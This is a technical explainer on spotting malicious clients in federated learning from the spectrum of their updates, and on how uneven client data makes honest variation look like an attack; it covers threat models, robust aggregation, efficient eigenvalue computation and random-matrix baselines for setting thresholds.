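# Detecting Byzantine clients in federated learning from the spectrum of their updates, and when data heterogeneity hides them

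## Federated learning, malicious clients and uneven data

Federated learning is a method of training one machine-learning model on data that never leaves its owners' phones, hospitals or banks. Each participant, called a client, trains the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes, called updates, to a central server, which combines them into the next version of the model. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) lists next-word prediction on Google's Gboard keyboard and credit-risk prediction at WeBank among its uses. Because the server never sees the data, it has no direct way to check that a client computed its update honestly or correctly. One family of defences looks for bad updates by examining how updates vary between clients, since a group of clients pushing the model the same way can leave a recognisable pattern. Honest clients with different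 data can leave a similar pattern, which causes most of the difficulty in detecting bad updates.

### One round of training

Federated learning and its name come from *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016). Training runs in rounds. In each round, the server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model's weights, a list of d numbers. Each chosen client trains the model on its own data and returns an update, a vector of d numbers describing how it would change the weights. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more training examples, and applies the average to the model. Even in small experiments, d is large. For example, the image classifier trained in *PRODIGY* (Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar, 2025) had 1,310,922 weights.

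An update can take two forms. In FedSGD, the client sends a single gradient, which gives the direction in which small changes to the weights would reduce its error fastest. In FedAvg, the client trains for several steps and sends the resulting change in the model's weights. FedAvg reaches good accuracy in fewer rounds, but long local training also makes the clients' models diverge more, which matters when interpreting differences between their updates.

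Khan and colleagues distinguish cross-device systems, where a tiny fraction of thousands to billions of phones takes part in each round, from cross-silo systems, where up to about a hundred institutions all take part in every round. A cross-device client may take part so rarely that the server has little besides its current update to assess it by.

If the server simply averages the updates, one malicious client can set the result to any value. Suppose ten clients each send a single number and nine of them send 1. If the tenth sends −1009, the average is (9 − 1009)/10 = −100. In any number of dimensions, one client can make the average of n updates equal any vector U by sending nU minus the sum of the other updates. In *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved that one client has the same control over any weighted sum with fixed, non-zero weights.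 They add that the server could set the malicious client's weight to zero, but only if it can detect that client. A cap on the length of updates would stop a value as extreme as −1009, but malicious updates of ordinary length are harder to deal with.

### Byzantine clients

A Byzantine client may send any update, through fault or malice. The term comes from the Byzantine generals problem, a distributed computing puzzle in which commanders must agree on a plan although some are traitors. Blanchard and colleagues say practical causes of such behavior include stalled processes and biases in how data samples are distributed across machines. In their model, all correct machines draw from the same data. A machine with skewed data therefore counts as faulty, but nearly every client in federated learning has skewed data.

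A round has n clients, of which f are Byzantine, so the attacker fraction is ε = f/n. The usual threat model requires ε to be below one half but places few other limits on the attackers. In Ergisi and colleagues' version, attackers can collude, know the server's method and see every honest update before choosing their own, while the server knows only n and f and has no clean data to test updates on. *SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) assumes slightly weaker attackers, who can see the model and estimate the defence's thresholds but cannot see honest clients' private data.

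Papers also differ on whether the same clients remain Byzantine. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) assumes the set is fixed throughout training. *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (Data and Diggavi, 2020) lets the attacker corrupt a different set in each round, which would undermine any detector that accumulates evidence against a client over time.

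The limit is one half because, if half the clients are Byzantine, they can behave as a second, equally plausible honest population, and the server would receive the same updates whichever half was Byzantine. Individual methods often tolerate a smaller share (Data and Diggavi's tolerates a quarter), and Khan and colleagues describe 20% malicious clients as a common benchmark in earlier studies.

### Uneven data

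McMahan and colleagues listed uneven data as a defining property of federated learning, because the data on a phone reflect only its owner. This unevenness is called heterogeneity, and the data are called non-IID, meaning that the clients' data are not independent draws from one common distribution.

A client might hold only cats and trucks from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small images in ten classes. Training on that client makes the model predict "cat" or "truck" more often and the other eight classes less often, since this lowers the error on every image the client has. A client with only frogs and ships makes the model predict "frog" or "ship" more often and "cat" or "truck" less often. Both clients are following the protocol. Either update alone would ruin the model, but the average of many such updates can still improve it.

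Researchers usually control how uneven the data is by drawing each client's class proportions from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to one. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019) did this in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, using a parameter α to set the skew. Clients approach the same mix of classes as α grows, and each ends up with a single class as α shrinks towards zero. The study gave 100 clients 500 CIFAR-10 images each. Even without an attack, accuracy was only 30.1% in the most skewed settings, but changing how the server accumulates updates raised it to 76.9%.

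The same value of α can produce different amounts of skew in different papers. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the ten classes, so α = 0.1 leaves 0.01 for each. Ergisi and colleagues also use α = 0.1, but they split each class among the clients separately, which makes each client's mix of classes less skewed and also gives clients unequal amounts of data. α also does not describe every kind of heterogeneity. In FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters that Ergisi and colleagues also use, each client is a different writer, and the clients differ in how they form their letters.

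### Noise that shrinks and differences that stay

Two honest updates can differ for two reasons, which Karimireddy and colleagues bound separately. The first is sampling noise. A client normally computes its gradient on a random batch of its examples, and another batch would give a slightly different gradient. Data and Diggavi show that if σ² bounds the expected squared distance between the gradient on one random example and the client's full gradient, then using a batch of b examples lowers the bound to σ²/b.

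The second reason is that clients hold different data. Even if the cat-and-truck client used every image it owns, its update would still favour cats and trucks, so larger batches don't remove this difference. The same split appears in Data and Diggavi's guarantee for their own training method, where the error terms due to sampling fall as the batch size b grows while the term due to dissimilar data remains. A server that asks for larger batches therefore reduces the sampling noise but is left with the differences due to data, which are the part of honest variation that is easiest to mistake for an attack.

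### Variance in one direction and in all of them

Each update is a point in a space of d dimensions, and the updates of a round form a cloud of n points. If a vector v of length one represents a direction in this space, the positions of the points along v are n numbers. The d × d covariance matrix Σ gives the variance of these numbers for any direction, as vᵀΣv.

An eigenvector of the covariance matrix Σ is a direction v that the matrix only rescales, so Σv = λv, and the factor λ is its eigenvalue. The eigenvectors are the axes of the cloud, at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its axis. The cloud is longest along the top eigenvector, which has the largest eigenvalue. A ball-shaped cloud has equal eigenvalues, while a cloud stretched along one axis has one large eigenvalue and many small ones. The full set of eigenvalues is called the spectrum.

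Two numbers summarise how much honest clients differ. Let μᵢ be the expected update of honest client i, with sampling noise averaged away, and let μ be the mean of the μᵢ. The honest spread is

ζ² = the average over honest clients of ‖μᵢ − μ‖²,

which adds up the differences over all d dimensions. Now let xᵢ be the update that client i really sends, noise included, and x̄ the honest mean. The top honest variance is

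λ₁ = the largest value, over all directions v, of the average of ⟨v, xᵢ − x̄⟩²,

where the angle brackets stand for the distance along v. This is the largest eigenvalue of the honest covariance matrix. When batches are large enough for the noise to be negligible, ζ² is the sum of all the honest eigenvalues and λ₁ is the biggest single one.

The same ζ² can go with very different values of λ₁. Suppose ζ² = 100. If honest clients differ equally in a hundred directions, λ₁ is 1, and an attack that adds a variance of 10 along any one direction is conspicuous. If all the honest differences lie along a single axis, λ₁ is 100, and the same attack along that axis raises the variance there by only 10%. We therefore need to know λ₁, not just ζ², to tell whether a detector that examines directions one at a time can work.

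The distinction also affects how accurately the server can estimate the average honest update. *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants* (Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan, 2025) proves that the squared error of its method is at most a constant times the largest eigenvalue of the honest updates' covariance. Standard rules such as the median and the trimmed mean have a similar guarantee only in terms of the sum of the eigenvalues, which can be up to d times as large. But the covariance of m updates has at most m − 1 non-zero eigenvalues, so in a round with 80 honest clients the sum is at most 79 times the largest eigenvalue, even when d is in the millions.

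### The spectral idea and the objection to it

Attackers who want to move the average have to push in a common direction. If their mean update sits at some distance from the honest mean (the shift, Δ), they stretch the cloud of client updates along the line between the two means. Spectral detection looks for this stretch and then for the clients at the far end of it. The statistical idea is older than federated learning. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) traces the removal of outliers along the top eigenvector to work on learning linear classifiers from maliciously corrupted data. *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020) applied spectral anomaly detection on the federated server, and the detector in *STAR-FL* (2026) still depends on poisoned updates being more alike than honest ones. But honest clients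 also stretch the cloud when their data differ. If half of them held mostly animals and half mostly vehicles, their updates would form a long axis with a tight group at either end, even with no attacker. Tripathi and colleagues tested a spectral defence on CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1. It held up well against some attacks, but had no consistent advantage over simpler methods where malicious updates remained "spectrally indistinguishable from benign ones".

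### Naming the bad clients and getting a good average

A defence against Byzantine clients can be designed to identify them, or only to produce a sound model despite them. Papers often do not distinguish these goals.

*FedRecover* (2022) treats detection as a binary classification problem in which each client is either malicious or not. A detector's performance is measured by its detection rate, the share of Byzantine clients it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of honest clients it flags. If 20 of 100 clients are Byzantine and a detector flags 18 of them along with 8 honest clients, its detection rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 10%. About three in ten of the flagged clients are honest. With the same two rates but only 2 Byzantine clients among the 100, about 85% of the flagged clients would be honest. An operator therefore needs an estimate of ε, the fraction of clients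 that are Byzantine, to work out from these rates how many flagged clients are likely to be honest.

Robust aggregation combines the clients' updates so that a minority of bad ones can move the result only a little, even if no one identifies them. The simplest example is taking the median of each coordinate. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) measures an aggregation rule by its worst-case squared error, divided by the average squared distance of the honest updates from their own mean. If f of the n clients are Byzantine, no rule can bring this ratio below f/(n − 2f). With 100 clients, the bound is one third when 20 are Byzantine and 2 when 40 are. Even the best rule therefore has a larger worst-case error when the honest clients' updates differ more from each other.

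Detecting Byzantine clients and training an accurate model are separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. A Byzantine client whose update is close to the honest mean will escape detection, but it does almost no harm in that round. A robust rule can also produce a poor model when every client is honest. In an example from Karimireddy and colleagues, just over half of an odd number of honest clients hold −1 and the rest hold +1, so the true mean is almost zero but the median is −1. They also trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with 20 clients, all honest, and made some digits much rarer than others. When the data were split unevenly among the clients, plain averaging reached 98.75% accuracy and the coordinate-wise median reached 80.36%, because the median largely ignored the rarer digits.

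Many spectral methods attempt both tasks at once, by scoring the clients, dropping the most suspicious and averaging the updates from the rest. The harm from a false positive then depends on which client is dropped. Dropping one of thirty clients with similar data barely changes the average. Clients with unusual data are more likely to be dropped by mistake because, as *FLARE* (2025) notes, their valid updates can look like statistical anomalies. If the server drops the only client that holds a rare class, the model may never learn that class.

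## Computing the spectrum of one round of updates

To get a spectrum from one round, the server chooses which layers to compare, limits the lengths of the updates, subtracts a centre, and computes the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of what remains. Each choice affects which attacks leave a visible eigenvalue. This requires less computation than some papers suggest, because a round usually has far fewer clients than the model has weights.

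### Layers and lengths

The server can compare whole updates or only the updates to some layers. Whole updates cover every layer, but the layers that change most dominate the result. Comparing only the last layer takes less computation but misses anything that happens in the others.

A single very long update can also dominate the spectrum. If a share ε of the clients is at distance Δ from the rest, it adds ε(1 − ε)Δ² to the variance along the line between the two groups. Suppose 49 of 50 clients send updates of length about 1 and the last sends one of length 1,000. That client adds about 0.02 × 0.98 × 1,000² = 19,600, so the top eigenvector points toward its update whatever the others sent, and a group of attackers that adds less variance shows up only in later eigenvalues.

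Clipping limits this effect by shrinking every update longer than some threshold to the threshold length. Normalising divides each update by its own length, so that all have length 1. This removes differences in length between honest clients, such as those that train for different numbers of steps, but it also hides attacks that rely on an update's size, because an ordinary update multiplied by 100 becomes identical to the original after normalising. Attacks that reverse an update's direction remain visible, since a normalised update and its exact reverse are a distance of 2 apart. The hidden size is harmless if the server also averages the normalised updates, but if it averages the originals, the oversized update enters the average at full size.

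Normalising can also produce large deviations among honest clients. If the model already fits a client's data well, the client's update is short and may be mostly sampling noise, which scaling to length 1 amplifies. Clipping leaves short updates unchanged but requires a threshold. The median update length in the round is a reasonable choice, because attackers who make up less than half the clients cannot push it outside the range of honest lengths.

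Checking the lengths of updates is not a substitute for computing the spectrum. Data and Diggavi explain why using updates whose d entries are independent noise of variance 1. Nearly all such updates have a length close to √d, which is 5,000 for d = 25 million. If 10 of n = 50 clients send the same vector of length 5,000, no check on length will find them, yet they move the average by about 1,000. They stand out in the spectrum because the honest updates scatter in different directions and produce eigenvalues near d/n = 500,000, while the ten identical updates produce one of about 0.2 × 0.8 × 5,000² = 4 million.

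### Centring

Variance measures deviation from the mean, so the server subtracts the mean update from every update. Mishra (2025), in *Spectral Sentinel*, writes the covariance matrix without this step, which adds the mean's squared length to the variance in the mean's direction. If honest updates have a mean of length 10 and a variance of 1 in every direction, the uncentred matrix has a top eigenvalue of 101 even when no client is Byzantine.

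The mean includes the attackers' updates, so when they shift by Δ, it moves εΔ towards them. This leaves the attackers (1 − ε)Δ from the mean and the honest clients εΔ from it on the other side. For Δ = 10, these distances are 8 and 2 when ε = 0.2, and 6 and 4 when ε = 0.4. The added variance, ε(1 − ε)Δ², rises from 16 to 24. The larger group of attackers therefore produces a larger eigenvalue, but its members are harder to pick out by their distance from the mean.

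The median of each coordinate is harder for attackers to move than the mean, but its error on uneven data adds variance, just as an uncentred mean does. The DnC ("divide-and-conquer") defence in Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's *Manipulating the Byzantine* centres on the mean. A server that removes clients one at a time can recompute the mean after each removal.

### A small matrix with the same eigenvalues

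The centred updates form the rows of an n × d matrix X. The covariance matrix Σ = XᵀX/n has d × d entries. Multiplying in the other order gives K = XXᵀ/n, which has only n × n entries. Each entry of K is the inner product of two clients' centred updates (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates), divided by n.

The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues. Suppose Ku = λu, where u has length 1 and λ is not zero. Multiplying both sides by Xᵀ gives

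Σ(Xᵀu) = XᵀXXᵀu/n = Xᵀ(Ku) = λ(Xᵀu).

The vector Xᵀu cannot be zero, because XXᵀu = nλu. It is therefore an eigenvector of Σ with the same eigenvalue λ. Multiplying an eigenvector of Σ by X proves the converse.

The unit-length eigenvector of Σ is v = Xᵀu/√(nλ), and client i's position along it is √(nλ) · uᵢ. The server can therefore find every client's position along the top eigenvector from K alone, without computing v.

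With 50 clients and 25 million weights, K has 2,500 entries and Σ has 6.25 × 10¹⁴. At four bytes per entry, K takes up 10 kilobytes and Σ takes up 2.5 petabytes. Filling K requires 1,275 different inner products, or about 32 billion multiplications, which one modern processor can easily handle. The updates take up 5 gigabytes, but the server can process them a slice of coordinates at a time and add up the partial inner products.

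Shejwalkar and Houmansadr say they shrink the updates first because the computation would otherwise take time of order d³, which is the time needed to decompose a d × d matrix. Data and Diggavi decompose the matrix of updates directly, which takes time proportional to n²d when there are fewer clients than weights. In the example, n²d is 6 × 10¹⁰ and d³ is 1.6 × 10²².

For a 50 × 50 matrix, a standard routine returns all the eigenvalues and eigenvectors almost instantly. For much larger matrices, power iteration finds just the top eigenvector. It starts from a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix, which stretches the part along the top eigenvector most. It converges slowly when the top two eigenvalues are close. The top eigenvector is then also unreliable, because a little noise can rotate it towards the second, so the server should examine both directions.

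One pass may not be enough, because attackers may lie along several perpendicular directions. Lee, Kolluri and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, therefore recompute the top direction after each round of removals. This takes little computation if the server has stored the uncentred inner products Mᵢⱼ = ⟨xᵢ, xⱼ⟩. The server deletes the removed clients' rows and columns, then replaces each remaining entry with Mᵢⱼ − rᵢ − rⱼ + m, where rᵢ is the mean of row i and m is the mean of all entries, both taken after the deletion. Dividing by the number of remaining clients gives the new K.

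### Sampling and mixing coordinates

The exact method needs a lot of memory and computation when there are many clients. With 10,000 clients and the same model, the updates fill a terabyte and computing K takes about 10¹⁵ multiplications. It may also be desirable for clients to upload less, or necessary for the server to discard each update soon after it arrives.

The simplest reduction is to compare a random sample of coordinates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr used 10,000 in their tests, which would be 0.04% of a model with 25 million weights. Multiplying the squared distance between two sampled updates by d/k, where k is the number of sampled coordinates, gives an estimate of the full squared distance that is correct on average. The estimate is good when the difference between the updates is spread over many coordinates and poor when the difference is concentrated in a few. If two groups of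 clients differ in only 1,000 of the 25 million coordinates, a sample of 10,000 has a 67% chance of containing none of them. The chance that five independent samples all miss them is 14%.

Data and Diggavi have the server announce the random coordinates first, so clients send only those and uploads shrink by a factor of d/k. The server also changes only those weights in that round, so an attack on any other weight has no effect. But this adds noise, and their bound on the variance of an honest update grows in proportion to d/k, which is 2,500 for k = 10,000.

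Zuo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning*, object that sampling can miss changes in the unsampled coordinates, and propose random projection instead. The server multiplies each update by a random k × d matrix, so that each of the k resulting numbers mixes many coordinates. With probability at least 1 − δ, this preserves the squared length of every combination of the n updates to within a relative error τ, provided that

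k ≥ (18/τ²)(n + 2 ln(2/δ)).

The eigenvalues of K then change by at most the same relative error. For 50 clients, a 10% error and a 1% risk of failure, k is about 109,000.

That is a large reduction from 25 million. But the formula always makes k more than 18 times n, so multiplying by a random matrix with no zeros takes more arithmetic than computing K exactly. Zuo and colleagues therefore favour a matrix made mostly of zeros. Lee and colleagues also use random projection, and report that their method runs over 300 times faster than earlier filtering when d exceeds 8,000. The earlier filter decomposes the d × d covariance matrix, so the speedup would be smaller against a filter that used the n × n matrix.

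### Sketching the clients

*Frequent Directions* (Ghashami, Phillips and colleagues, 2015) describes an algorithm of the same name that reduces the number of rows and leaves their length d unchanged. The algorithm reads the updates one at a time and keeps a summary (sketch) of ℓ rows. When the sketch is full, it rotates the rows until they are at right angles to each other, then subtracts the smallest squared length from all the squared lengths. This empties at least one row for the next update.

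If B is the sketch of X, then for every direction v of length 1 and every r smaller than ℓ,

0 ≤ ‖Xv‖² − ‖Bv‖² ≤ ‖X − Xᵣ‖²/(ℓ − r),

where Xᵣ is the best approximation to X that uses only r directions, and the squared norm on the right adds up the squares of all the entries. After division by n, the right-hand side is the sum of all the eigenvalues after the r largest, divided by ℓ − r. Suppose 1,000 clients have eigenvalues that add up to 40 after the first ten. A sketch of 50 rows then understates the variance in any direction by at most 40/(50 − 10) = 1, and an eigenvalue of 10 comes out between 9 and 10.

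The method saves memory only if the sketch has fewer rows than there are clients. Mishra used 256 rows for 32 clients in one experiment, so row compression cannot explain the reported drop in memory use from 8.1 gigabytes to 260 megabytes.

Each row of the sketch combines several clients' updates, so the server can score individual clients only if it has kept their updates or requests them again. It also cannot remove one client's update from a finished sketch. Centring is awkward because the mean is unknown until the last update arrives. However, several servers can each sketch their own clients' updates and merge the results.

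### Layers and blocks

The server can compute the matrix K exactly by working layer by layer. Inner products are sums over coordinates, so K for the whole model is the sum of the matrices for its layers. For a model with 60 layers and 50 clients, the server can store 60 matrices of size 50 × 50, or 150,000 numbers in all, and examine each one before adding them.

The losses come from making a separate decision in each layer. A shift spread over many layers may be too weak to detect in any one of them. In Mishra's comparison, layer-wise detection reached 94.3% of the full-model detection rate. False alarms also accumulate. If each of 60 independent layer tests flags 1% of honest clients, about 45% of honest clients will be flagged by at least one test.

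Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, proved that filtering blocks of coordinates separately lets the worst-case error grow with √d again. Adding the block matrices before removing any clients avoids this, because their sum equals the matrix for the whole model.

### When the server sees only the sum

All of these methods require the server to read individual updates, or at least to compare them. Many systems prevent this, because a server may be able to reconstruct a client's data from its update. Secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates. Its first version for federated learning, according to *Privacy-Preserving Federated Averaging with Byzantine Aggregators in Asynchronous Networks* (2026), used random masks shared between pairs of clients. One client added the mask to its update and the other subtracted it, so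 each masked update looked random but the masks canceled in the sum.

The sum gives the server the mean but not the variance. For example, two clients sending 1 and 1 produce the same sum as two sending 101 and −99. *CQSA* (2026) notes that secure aggregation limits the server's ability to detect Byzantine behaviour. A robust rule such as the median may not solve the problem either. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) calls it unclear whether such rules are compatible with existing secure aggregation tools, which mainly compute linear sums.

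Some recent protocols reveal slightly more than the sum. *FORTA* (2025) describes schemes that look for outliers using the distances between pairs of updates, without giving the server the updates themselves. If the server learns those distances exactly, it can recover the whole spectrum. Let Dᵢⱼ be the squared distance between updates i and j, D̄ᵢ the average of row i of these numbers, and D̄ the average of them all. Then

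⟨xᵢ − x̄, xⱼ − x̄⟩ = −½(Dᵢⱼ − D̄ᵢ − D̄ⱼ + D̄),

and dividing by n gives the entries of K. For 50 clients, 1,225 distances are enough. They do not reveal the lengths of the updates, so the protocol itself would have to enforce any clipping. They also show the server which clients have similar updates, and so probably similar data.

*SRFed* (Lu, 2026) uses functional encryption, in which a special key lets its holder compute one chosen function of encrypted data. The server learns the scalar projection of each layer of a client's model onto the same layer of the global model, and it clusters clients by these projections. Lu chose this approach because the noise in differential privacy lowers accuracy, while computing jointly on secret or encrypted updates takes much more processing and communication. But because the global model fixes the directions in advance, the server cannot search for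 the direction in which clients differ most, and it would miss a group that differs from the rest only in directions orthogonal to the global model's layers.

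## Deciding what honest variation should look like

To interpret a spectrum, a server needs to know how much variation to expect from honest updates. A top eigenvalue of 500 suggests an attack if honest clients would normally produce 50, but not if they would produce 600. The server can assume an upper bound on honest variance, estimate one from a source it trusts, or calculate the spectrum that random noise would produce.

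### Assumed bounds

Proofs about federated learning routinely assume a limit on how much honest clients differ. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Data via Gradient Splitting* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) assumes that every honest client's expected gradient lies within a distance κ of the overall gradient. *FedLore* (Liu, 2026) limits only the average squared distance, the honest spread ζ². Both proofs need only some finite limit, but a detector needs its value, which depends on the model, the data and the stage of training. Liu, Chen and colleagues add that κ² grows with the number of weights, so a value measured on a small model may be too low for a large one.

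Attackers cannot influence a bound fixed in advance, but a bound on ζ² can be far too loose as a bound on λ₁, the variance in a single direction. If ζ² is 100 but λ₁ is only 1, an alarm at 100 lets a fifth of the clients shift by almost 25 without triggering it, while an alarm at 2 would limit them to about 2.5.

Clipping every update to length at most L limits the variance in any direction to at most L², without any assumptions. But the attackers' updates are clipped too, so the spectrum can never exceed this bound, and the bound is useless for detection.

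### Trusted data and trusted clients

Some defences give the server a small clean dataset. In FLTrust, which Tripathi and colleagues describe, the server computes a gradient on this "root" data and gives more weight to client updates that point in a similar direction. The server could also use this data to build a reference spectrum, by drawing many batches, computing a gradient on each and measuring how the gradients vary. This would capture the current model's sampling noise without any theory about the shape of that noise.

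Batches drawn from the server's root data would not capture the differences between clients, because they all come from one dataset. If the root data has labels, the server can imitate clients with skewed classes by drawing batches with uneven class proportions, but imitating a hospital's unusual scanner or a person's handwriting requires examples of them. Tripathi and colleagues also object that a server coordinating phones usually has no labelled data, and that collecting some would undermine the privacy that motivates federated learning. They set their threshold from the server's past averages instead.

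Trusted clients are a better source for estimating honest variation than trusted data, because their updates contain real differences between clients. A consortium of hospitals, for instance, could run a few rounds with only the members it has audited and use their updates to set a bound. That bound covers only the kinds of data those members hold, so an honest newcomer with different patients could exceed it.

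### The Marchenko-Pastur law

A server with neither a bound nor a trusted source can work out what spectrum pure noise would produce. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur derived this spectrum in 1967. Their law assumes that the entries of the n × d matrix X are independent, with mean zero and the same variance s², and that n and d grow together with d/n approaching a constant. *Computational Information Geometry for Binary Classification of High-Dimensional Random Tensors* contrasts this with the classical case, in which the number of samples grows while the dimension stays fixed, and the sample covariance matrix approaches the true one. When both grow together, the sample covariance matrix does not approach the true one, and its eigenvalues stay spread out even though the true variance is the same in every direction.

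For the covariance matrix XᵀX/n, the non-zero eigenvalues settle between the edges

λ₋ = s²(1 − √(d/n))² and λ₊ = s²(1 + √(d/n))².

When d is larger than n, the density of the non-zero eigenvalues at a point x between the edges is

√((λ₊ − x)(x − λ₋)) / (2πs²x).

With n = 50 clients, d = 10,000 weights and s² = 1, √(d/n) is about 14.14, and the edges are 13.14² ≈ 173 and 15.14² ≈ 229. The eigenvalues are near 200 although the true variance in every direction is 1, because fifty centred points span at most 49 directions. The total variance, about 9,800 after centring, is spread over those 49 directions, or about 200 for each. In a real round the largest eigenvalue may be a unit or two above 229, so a threshold needs a small margin.

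The server usually has to estimate s² from the same round. The average eigenvalue is unreliable for this, since one attack eigenvalue of 5,000 would raise the average from 200 to about 298. The median would barely move, and dividing it by d/n gives a reasonable estimate of s².

The edges also depend on the number of clients, so a trial with trusted clients that sets the threshold should have as many clients as the rounds the server will check. The upper edge is about 229 with 50 clients, but (1 + √1,000)² ≈ 1,064 with 10. A server that took its threshold from ten audited hospitals and applied it to a round of fifty would miss any attack whose eigenvalue lay between those two values.

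For larger models the predicted band becomes narrow. With 50 clients and 25 million weights, its edges are about 498,600 and 501,400, less than 0.6% apart. The law would then be a very sensitive test, but small departures from its assumptions would also look like attacks. Mishra applies the law to honest clients with uneven data, assuming that each coordinate's variance is bounded, which is much weaker than requiring independent entries of equal variance.

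### Correlated weights and unequal noise

Suppose the 10,000 weights in the example form 100 groups of 100, and all the weights in a group always change by the same amount. Each weight still has variance 1, but there are only 100 independent directions, each with variance 100. The edges become 100(1 ± √(100/50))², or about 17 and 583. A server using 229 as the upper edge would probably raise an alarm in every round, even though every client was honest.

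A more general form of the law covers any true covariance matrix. Let H be the distribution of its eigenvalues, and let m(z) be the average of 1/(λ − z) over the eigenvalues λ of the n × n matrix K. In the limit,

z = −1/m + (d/n) ∫ t/(1 + tm) dH(t),

where t runs over the true eigenvalues. Solving for m gives the density of the observed eigenvalues and hence their edges. If all the true eigenvalues are equal to s², the equation reduces to the original law. The difficulty is that the server needs to know H, and fifty updates reveal little about a distribution of millions of eigenvalues.

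Some clients may also be noisier than others. When d is much larger than n, the noise vectors of different clients are nearly at right angles, so K is almost diagonal and each eigenvalue is roughly one client's squared noise length divided by n. *Q-LocalAdam* (2026) split CIFAR-10 at α = 0.1, which gave clients between 1,040 and 9,826 examples. If each client trains once through its data with the same batch size, the largest client takes more than nine times as many noisy steps as the smallest, and its accumulated noise has roughly nine times the variance. The eigenvalues would then differ by a factor of about nine, rather than by 0.6%, and the top eigenvector would point to the client with the most data.

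Heavy tails can remove the upper edge. *Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra* (2026) cites proofs that when matrix entries are so prone to extreme values that their variance is infinite, the spectrum converges to a different, heavy-tailed law and the largest eigenvalues have power-law tails. Very large eigenvalues would then occur occasionally by chance, so there would be no natural place to set a threshold.

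### Spikes above a bulk

The spiked covariance model allows for structure as well as noise. It gives the true covariance matrix the form

Σ = θ₁v₁v₁ᵀ + … + θᵣvᵣvᵣᵀ + s²I,

where v₁ to vᵣ are a few directions at right angles, θ₁ to θᵣ are the extra variances along them, and I is the identity matrix. Most eigenvalues form the noise bulk and the few others are spikes. Baik and Silverstein, in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, worked out where the observed eigenvalues end up. A spike emerges from the bulk only if it is large enough, which *Central limit theorems for eigenvalues in a spiked population model* (2008) puts at more than 1 + √(d/n) times the noise variance. Bai and Yao (2008), in *Limit theorems for sample eigenvalues in a generalized spiked population model*, replaced the term s²I with an arbitrary covariance matrix, so the model can also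 accommodate correlated weights.

A server using this model allows for a certain number of large eigenvalues, or spikes, of a certain size from honest clients. It checks for an additional spike or one that is too large, so it needs some idea of how many spikes honest clients produce.

### Measured spectra

Even within a single dataset, gradient noise is far from having the equal variances required by the Marchenko-Pastur law. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Overlooked Structure of Stochastic Gradients*, held a network's weights fixed and computed gradients on thousands of random batches. The eigenvalues of the gradients' covariance matrix roughly followed a power law, with the k-th eigenvalue proportional to k⁻ˢ. For LeNet, a small image classifier, the exponent s was 1.26 to 1.30 on CIFAR-10 and 1.30 to 1.43 on MNIST. For a two-layer network on MNIST, it was about 0.87. These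 values cover both trained and untrained networks.

With an exponent of 1.3, the first of a thousand such eigenvalues accounts for about 28% of their sum. *Communication-Efficient Federated Low-Rank Update Algorithm and its Connection to Implicit Regularization* (2024) measures effective rank by the stable rank, which for a matrix of centred updates is the sum of the covariance eigenvalues divided by the largest. The stable rank would be about 3.5 for this power law, compared with about 43 in the Marchenko-Pastur example with 50 clients. Even clients with identical data distributions would therefore produce a few eigenvalues much larger than the rest.

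The same experiments make infinite variance an unlikely explanation. Xie and colleagues tested the 62,006 weights of a LeNet on CIFAR-10. Within one gradient, the sizes of the entries were consistent with a power law in 81.8% of cases for an untrained network. But when they followed each weight's gradient values from batch to batch, the values were consistent with a normal distribution for 66.8% of weights and with a power law for none. The extreme entries come from some weights always varying more than others, not from occasional jumps in individual weights. A detector for such clients should allow for unequal variances, while heavy-tailed noise seems a smaller concern at ordinary batch sizes.

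Many of the largest eigenvalues of gradients can be traced to classes. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, repeatedly found that in classifiers with C classes, the largest eigenvalue came from the mean of all gradients and the next C − 1 came from differences between the classes' mean gradients. About C² smaller eigenvalues, tied to pairs of classes, lay between these and the bulk. Papyan established the causes by removing each component mathematically and checking which eigenvalues disappeared. Centring removes the first eigenvalue but leaves the class directions. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) found a related pattern in the features that trained networks compute from CIFAR-10 images. The leading eigenvalues carried the ten class means, so the power-law fits had to start at the eleventh.

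Updates also occupy few directions over the course of training. In *Recycling Model Updates in Federated Learning*, Azam, Hosseinalipour and colleagues (2022) trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and collected one gradient per epoch. Explaining 95–99% of the variance often took as few as one principal component for every ten gradients. *Adversarial Client Detection via Non-parametric Subspace Monitoring* (2023) pooled 2,500 updates from five federated clients over 500 rounds and also found that far fewer components than updates explained 95–99.9% of the variance.

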